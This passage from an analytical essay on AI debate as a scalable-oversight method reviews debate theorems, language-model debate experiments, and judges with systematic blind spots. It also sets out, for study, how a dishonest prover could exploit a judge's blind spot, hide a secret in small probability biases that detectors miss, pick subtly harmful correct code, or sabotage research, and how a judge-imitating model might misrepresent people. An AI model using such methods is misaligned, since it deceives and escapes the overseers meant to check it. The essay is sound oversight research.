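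The condition in prover-estimator debate already has the better form, because it compares the estimator with its own best response. A trainer who watches only the estimator's reward isn't measuring how close the estimator is to that best response. The reward also falls when the prover becomes more honest, so a drop may mean that training is working.

Lechner and colleagues also suggest that training debaters to cooperate may work better than making them compete. In their example, everyone knows the answers to most of the questions, but the argument that will convince the judge changes unpredictably, so a prover can lose half of those debates however well it plays. The answer to one other question is unknown, but a single verdict reveals it. A prover that keeps guessing at this question forever also loses half the time, so it still counts as optimal in the worst case. Half of its guesses are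 wrong, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

This argument against competition is weaker than it may seem. A prover that learned from the first verdict would also be optimal in the worst case and would stop making mistakes, so the example shows only that the criterion doesn't require learning. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of giving correct answers, even though they never see the correct answers. When the honesty of AI systems is in doubt, assuming they have this goal means assuming much of what debate is supposed to achieve.

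The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying for training. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, all questions have the same answer, but for each question one of the four possible exchanges of arguments misleads the judge. Cooperating debaters can still make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. But suppose a third of the verdicts are simply wrong. The other two-thirds are right three times in four, so a verdict is right exactly half the time and carries no information. If k verdicts are wrong over 3k rounds, the debaters can only guess and make about 1.5k mistakes.

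For harder sets of possible judges, k wrong verdicts can force the debaters into on the order of k × D mistakes, where D is the number they can be forced to make when every verdict is right. By contrast, a learner who sees the true answers, except for k corrupted ones, needs to make only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. A trainer therefore cannot assume that a judge who errs 1 per cent of the time will produce a prover with the same error rate.

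### Experiments with language models

Earlier experiments with language models found that debate helped mainly when the judge could not see the decisive evidence, for instance when only the debaters had read a passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, as critic, stated whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a program can check.

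The table shows the change in the judge's F1 score, which averages its performance on correct and on incorrect solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of just summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
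|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so we can't tell from five pairings which matters more, or whether both simply reflect how capable the models are. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first pairing's gain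 to 7.3 points.

This experiment bears on whether the judge can settle a dispute and whether a copy of the prover can detect the prover's mistakes. The evidence on the second question is mixed. Models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems classified solutions correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Most of the critics' errors were endorsements of wrong solutions, so a copy often misses the prover's mistakes. An estimator would not need to find these mistakes, but it would need their frequency, which a critic that only agrees or disagrees doesn't provide.

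The experiment did not test stability, trainability or soundness. The models received no training, and adding rebuttals changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the pairings where debate helped, so there was hardly any recursion to study. Elasky and colleagues say the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. This misdescribes the theory, which is about a recursive protocol, but their conclusion is still fair because nobody trained the proposer to hide its mistakes.

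Guan and Hou trained both roles of prover-estimator debate, so their experiment tests trainability, but it provides little evidence about the other conditions. Training failed in the runs they tried. To represent the stability condition, they had the judge check each final claim several times and take a majority vote. That reduces the judge's random errors, but it leaves the argument that depends on that claim as fragile as before. The estimator gave one probability per subclaim instead of the joint distribution that the corrected protocol requires. In a run without training, some apparently perfect scores came from answers that contained no valid probability.

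They had also planned to check whether a prover can obfuscate against a calibrated estimator, but their estimator never became calibrated, so they could not test this. Even a successful run would have provided only limited evidence, because a person can answer the questions by reading the passage, and a flaw that neither debater can find is unlikely.

Neither experiment therefore tests soundness directly. A direct test needs questions where the experimenter knows where the flaw is but the debaters can't find it. The factoring example would work, with the experimenter multiplying two large secret primes and giving the debaters only the product. A prover trained to claim that the product is prime should beat a challenger in ordinary recursive debate almost every time, but should get almost no payoff against a trained estimator. The experimenter could then privately give the prover one of the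 factors. If the prover's payoff jumps, the size of the jump would measure how much the guarantee depends on shared knowledge.

Irving wrote in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that UK AISI hoped to build datasets that probe for them. Barnes also asked for a higher standard, with well-informed judges who engage deeply and a protocol that reaches the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a significant margin is a much lower standard. The results of Elasky and colleagues meet that lower standard in three pairings, but in those pairings the judges did only about as well as the critics, who still made many mistakes.

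## Checking the human judge and what the verdict leaves out

In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a program could check the judges because every problem had a known answer. The theorems about debate include no such check. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the full computation is a plan in natural language that specifies which questions to ask the judge and how to combine the answers. The correct answer is whatever this plan would produce if carried out completely with this judge. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the mistake becomes part of the definition of "correct", and a sound debate reliably leads to a wrong answer.

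### A judge with a blind spot

Suppose a prover falsely claims that a change to a payment system can never refund a customer twice. The claim counts as established if at least five of nine supporting checks hold, so d = 1 and, for a unanimous vote, ρ = 1.8. The judge assesses most checks correctly but accepts any claim that two operations cannot run at the same moment, even when it is false.

An ordinary mix of nine false checks might include three about timing. The judge wrongly accepts those three and correctly rejects the other six, so the prover loses the vote. If the prover instead offers nine false timing checks, the judge accepts them all. In the sampled debates of Li and colleagues, the prover then wins every run, however often the challenger repeats the debate.

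In prover-estimator debate, an estimator that reports the facts gives the claim and every check a probability of 0. The prover bets that this is too low, the judge mistakenly accepts the check, and the estimator loses a full point. An estimator that predicts the judge's mistake gives a probability of 1 to the claim and every check, and loses only the opening reward, (1/1.8)², or about 0.31. Training therefore teaches the estimator to agree with the judge's mistake.

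A prover that correctly answers no and supports it with nine checks unrelated to timing also earns 0.31 against the estimator's best reply, so the rewards don't favour the right answer. The theorems rule this case out by assuming that, with this judge, only one of the two answers has an argument that would survive a full check. If timing checks were the only evidence available, that assumption would hold, and the theorems would guarantee the wrong answer.

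Charlie Steiner raised a similar problem in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Suppose people rate claims as probable whenever their tone is positive and improbable whenever it is negative. The estimator could try to predict these ratings, but the ratings may be inconsistent with each other. Steiner suspected that the prover could then always catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself.

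The payment example supports this suspicion. The prover sees the estimator's probability for the claim before splitting the claim. If the probability is at most one half, the prover bets that it is too low and offers the timing checks. Otherwise, the prover bets that it is too high and offers the other checks. Whatever the estimator does, this prover earns at least 0.43 on average, more than the 0.31 it would get by always offering one kind of evidence.

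Irving replied that safety depends on two separate questions, whether the full computation and every slightly altered version of it are safe, and whether training on debates produces one of these versions. A biased judge can make the full computation unsafe regardless of training. Irving was particularly worried about automated safety research, because many organisations plan to supervise it with methods like debate, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

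### Which errors a protocol could tolerate

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for protocols that stay safe even if the judge has blind spots. Random errors are the easiest to deal with, because they average out over enough questions. If designers know which questions people get wrong, they can handle those separately, for instance by letting debaters block such claims. For the remaining case, where designers don't know which questions the judge gets wrong, Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution.

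The protocol then lets the challenger choose a classifier that labels every possible question "reject" or "keep", and rewrite the judge's answer to any rejected question. The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when its argument would survive errors on any set of questions within that limit. In the payment example, the challenger could reject all timing questions and change the judge's nine yes answers to no. It doesn't have to know that the judge is wrong about timing, only that the prover's whole case depends on one rare type of question.

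But the result depends on which distribution ε refers to. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions trained debaters put to them. A code reviewer who gets every question about timing wrong, and no others, would have an error rate of 1 per cent if timing made up 1 per cent of their normal questions. In these debates, the error rate would rise to 100 per cent if training led the debaters to ask only about timing.

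Neither distribution works well here. If ε limits the share of normal questions, the challenger could reject every question about this code change, because together they are a tiny fraction of what people normally receive. An honest prover could then never win. If ε limits the share of questions in the debates, the challenger can reject only 1 per cent of the timing questions, which is too few to defeat the prover.

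Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. Only a tiny fraction of all the answers are relevant to this program, so the challenger can rewrite every relevant one. Irving didn't address this analogy in his reply.

It might be better to measure errors as a share of the leaves in the tree for the question at hand. For example, a tree of unanimous majorities of nine with d = 5 still gives the right result if any 5 per cent of its 59,049 leaves are wrong. But the trainer would need to know that the judge's error rate stays below 5 per cent in every tree the prover might build, including one made up only of timing questions.

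The classifier is also too large to write down. Irving suggests instead using a copy of the challenger, saved after it has seen the question. The debaters can ask this copy whether it would reject a given question, and they reset it each time so that it can't adapt to earlier ones. The trainer tests it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy must have worked out its objections before the debate starts.

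Wei Dai also asked how anyone could determine ε without knowing the true answers. Irving offered two partial solutions. Larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with the judge's. Otherwise, the trainer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks, then lower it a little. This second method finds roughly the largest ε that still allows progress, which may differ considerably from the judge's actual error rate.

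Training may also raise the judge's error rate above what tests show. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Earlier human experiments may be too encouraging for another reason. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed studies in which simple oversight protocols seemed to work, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

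### How much a judge has to read

Larger teams of judges are practical only if each debate needs little judging. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity, which measures the least judging a debate needs.

Let f be a function that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing messages. The judge then reads up to ℓ bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read, and decides by a fixed rule. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest ℓ for which the debater with the right answer can always win. The messages can be any length, since ℓ counts only the bits the judge reads.

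The lower bound comes from counting. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so reading ℓ bits can go at most 2^ℓ ways, and across all of them the judge's rule covers fewer than 2^ℓ different bits. If f depends on all n input bits, the rule has to cover every one, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20. A judge who reads bits at random and errs up to a third of the time can read at most about three fewer.

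The method in which the challenger names one faulty gate comes close to this limit. It requires the judge to read log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. Another method takes fewer bits for some shallow circuits. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing one input of the current gate until they reach a single bit of the original input. The judge reads these choices and that bit, so the total number of bits is one more than the number of levels in the circuit. But for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, this method takes 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for naming a gate.

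Proving that some problem requires the judge to read much more would be very hard. If the judge had to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for a function in NP, that function would also need circuits with at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

These results assume all-powerful debaters. For an AND of 59,049 leaves, the judge needs to read only about 19 bits, because the debaters already know the value of every leaf. If the leaves are human judgments, someone has to collect them first, and Li and colleagues' lower bound of 57,869 questions includes that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge must read when the debaters are limited and the leaves are human judgments.

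Judges have so little to read that a trainer could use a panel of experts for each debate. But the verdict depends on a single gate, and if the whole panel makes the same mistake about that gate, nothing else in the debate will correct it.

### Winning while passing on something else

Even a judge without blind spots decides only the question being debated. Suppose a prover correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants readers to conclude that the owners neglected its maintenance. It can choose true evidence that both proves the danger and suggests neglect. The verdict is correct, but the debate has no rule about what else the evidence suggests.

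Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a prover whose official goal is to win and whose hidden goal is to reveal a fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. The prover considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above some threshold, and chooses among them partly by how well they serve the hidden goal. The leak is the mutual information between Q and everything the judge sees, given the question. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about Q the debate removes, which is at most one, but not whether the judge notices.

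Holland and colleagues apply this model to doubly-efficient debate for judges whose answers vary, where the prover states the probability that each step yields a 1. To reveal Q, the prover adds a small bias Δ to every probability if Q is +1 and subtracts it if Q is −1.

With K = 1, a bias below 1/2,400 leaves the prover's chance of winning within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the honest computation would accept. But even a bias this small can reveal Q. Suppose the computation has 5.76 million steps, each close to a fair coin flip. A bias of 1/2,400 raises or lowers the number of ones by about 2,400, which is twice the standard deviation of 1,200. A reader who knows the unbiased probabilities can then infer Q correctly from the total about 98 per cent of the time.

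In general, Holland and colleagues prove that over T steps the leak is at least on the order of h × min(1, Δ²T), where h is the initial uncertainty about Q. Their discussion has ΔT, but the theorem and its proof give Δ²T. The proof assumes that every step's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 and that Q is initially uncertain. If the prover halves the bias Δ, it needs four times as many steps to leak the same amount.

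A larger bias leaks the secret faster but makes the prover more likely to lose. With K = 1, the challenger objects when its own estimate differs from the prover's probability by 1/300 or more. An objection can also reveal the secret, because the judge then sees the probability the prover stated. For example, honest estimates from 1,000 samples are whole thousandths, so with a known bias of 0.0003, a stated probability of 0.4123 means that Q is +1, and 0.4117 means that it is −1.

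As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to a drift over the last W steps, even if no single step is far off. The judge then checks whether the prover's probabilities over those steps were too high or too low on average. An unbiased prover wins with probability at least 3/5 when its claim is true, while one whose bias is at least 1/(150√W) wins with probability at most 1/150 (for K = 1).

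Detecting a bias of 1/2,400 this way requires a W of 256. The paper's sample sizes then require about 11 billion answers from the judge, compared with 20 million for an objection to a single step. Smaller biases still go undetected, and so do some of the same size. For example, the prover could raise the odd steps and lower the even ones if Q is +1, and do the opposite if it is −1. These deviations cancel over the window but reveal just as much to a reader who knows the pattern. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy addresses only the strategy they study and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

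They don't analyse prover-estimator debate, where the prover also chooses how to split each claim and where the debate continues. These choices give the prover other ways to send a message without losing reward.

### Making free choices unpredictable

Pfau and Irving consider the same freedom in an AI system's answers in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Many tasks have several correct solutions, so a system with a hidden purpose could give sound advice on experiments but consistently leave out one kind of problem, or choose correct code that makes a later attack easier. Pfau and Irving want the system to choose at random among equally good solutions, so that its choices carry no hidden information and can't serve a hidden purpose over many tasks.

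A direct reward for randomness is not enough. If the system randomises the names of its variables, for example, its code becomes less predictable but no safer. Pfau and Irving therefore propose a game between the system and an opponent:

1. The opponent secretly chooses a classifier that labels some solutions as bad.
2. The system gives a solution. If the classifier does not label it as bad, the system wins.
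3. If it does, the opponent wins only if it can produce a solution that scores about as well and that the classifier accepts.

Suppose there are eight equally good programs and one of them makes an attack easier. If the system always chooses the harmful program, the opponent can label it bad, offer one of the other seven and win every time. If the system favours some programs, the opponent can accept only the one the system chooses least often and label the other seven bad. The system therefore does best by choosing all eight equally often, although this guarantees it a win only one time in eight. The harmful program then also appears only one time in eight.

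For the general case, Pfau and Irving assume that every bad solution is close to a good one that scores about as well. With unlimited computing power, the equilibrium then gives a good solution at least half the time. They describe this very weak guarantee as a starting point. To make training practical, they suggest using short prompts as classifiers, so that irrelevant choices such as variable names would not affect the game.

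A commenter objected that the opponent could just as well label the good solutions as bad. A system that would otherwise always behave well would then have to misbehave about half the time to avoid losing. Pfau replied that the opponent would do better with classifiers for narrow categories, most of them unrelated to safety. This reply is plausible but unproven. The commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a careful person would do. Pfau pointed out that this requires capable people to supply examples and could limit the system to human ability.

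Pfau also proposed a test in which an experimenter trains a model to write code with security flaws, then trains it on the game and measures whether the rate of flaws returns to normal.

### Where the soundness theorem fits in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example with false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The sketch's four main claims are that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that the agent makes few mistakes at any such equilibrium, that its error rate stays low in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable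 harm.

The soundness theorem supports only parts of the argument for the first two claims, as the table shows.

| What the sketch has to establish | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of realistic size can play at an equilibrium | The soundness theorem | An estimator small enough to train |
| Training reaches such an equilibrium | Signs that more training gains little | Evidence that the models aren't avoiding well-rewarded strategies |
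| The agent's answers match the full computation, up to small changes | The soundness theorem | Stable arguments for the questions at hand |
| The full computation gives true answers to most questions, even with small changes | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Evidence for questions that nobody can check |
| The model that imitates the human judge is accurate | Tests of its ability to deceive | An argument that covers more capable models |
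| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | Evidence that updates come often enough |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The offline datacentre and its regular resets | An argument for high-stakes uses |

According to the sketch, getting good human input is likely to be one of the most challenging parts. A second problem is that a model imitating the judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the agent.

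The full computation can also go wrong when every individual ruling is right. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" in two senses. If a prover changes a term's meaning between subclaims in this way, a judge who sees one leaf at a time may accept each one, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose the switch. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, existing protocols such as debate may also fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

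The last claim in the sketch must cover any errors that the earlier claims allow. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and the error rate is 10 per cent, 1,000 of them may be wrong. The company must assume that a hostile system has coordinated these errors, and show that no combination of 1,000 bad actions in the datacentre could do unacceptable damage. It would also use the final paper only if the paper passed several debates in a row. But repeating a prover-estimator debate on one question does not generally protect against a wrong answer, and a flaw the judge cannot detect would pass every time.

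*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for mostly justifying a system after its developers have built it. In industries where failures can kill people, a safety case guides work on hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it specifies how to train the agent and keep training it while it is in use. But it focuses on sabotaged research and leaves other dangers, such as an assistant that manipulates the company's researchers, to a separate argument.
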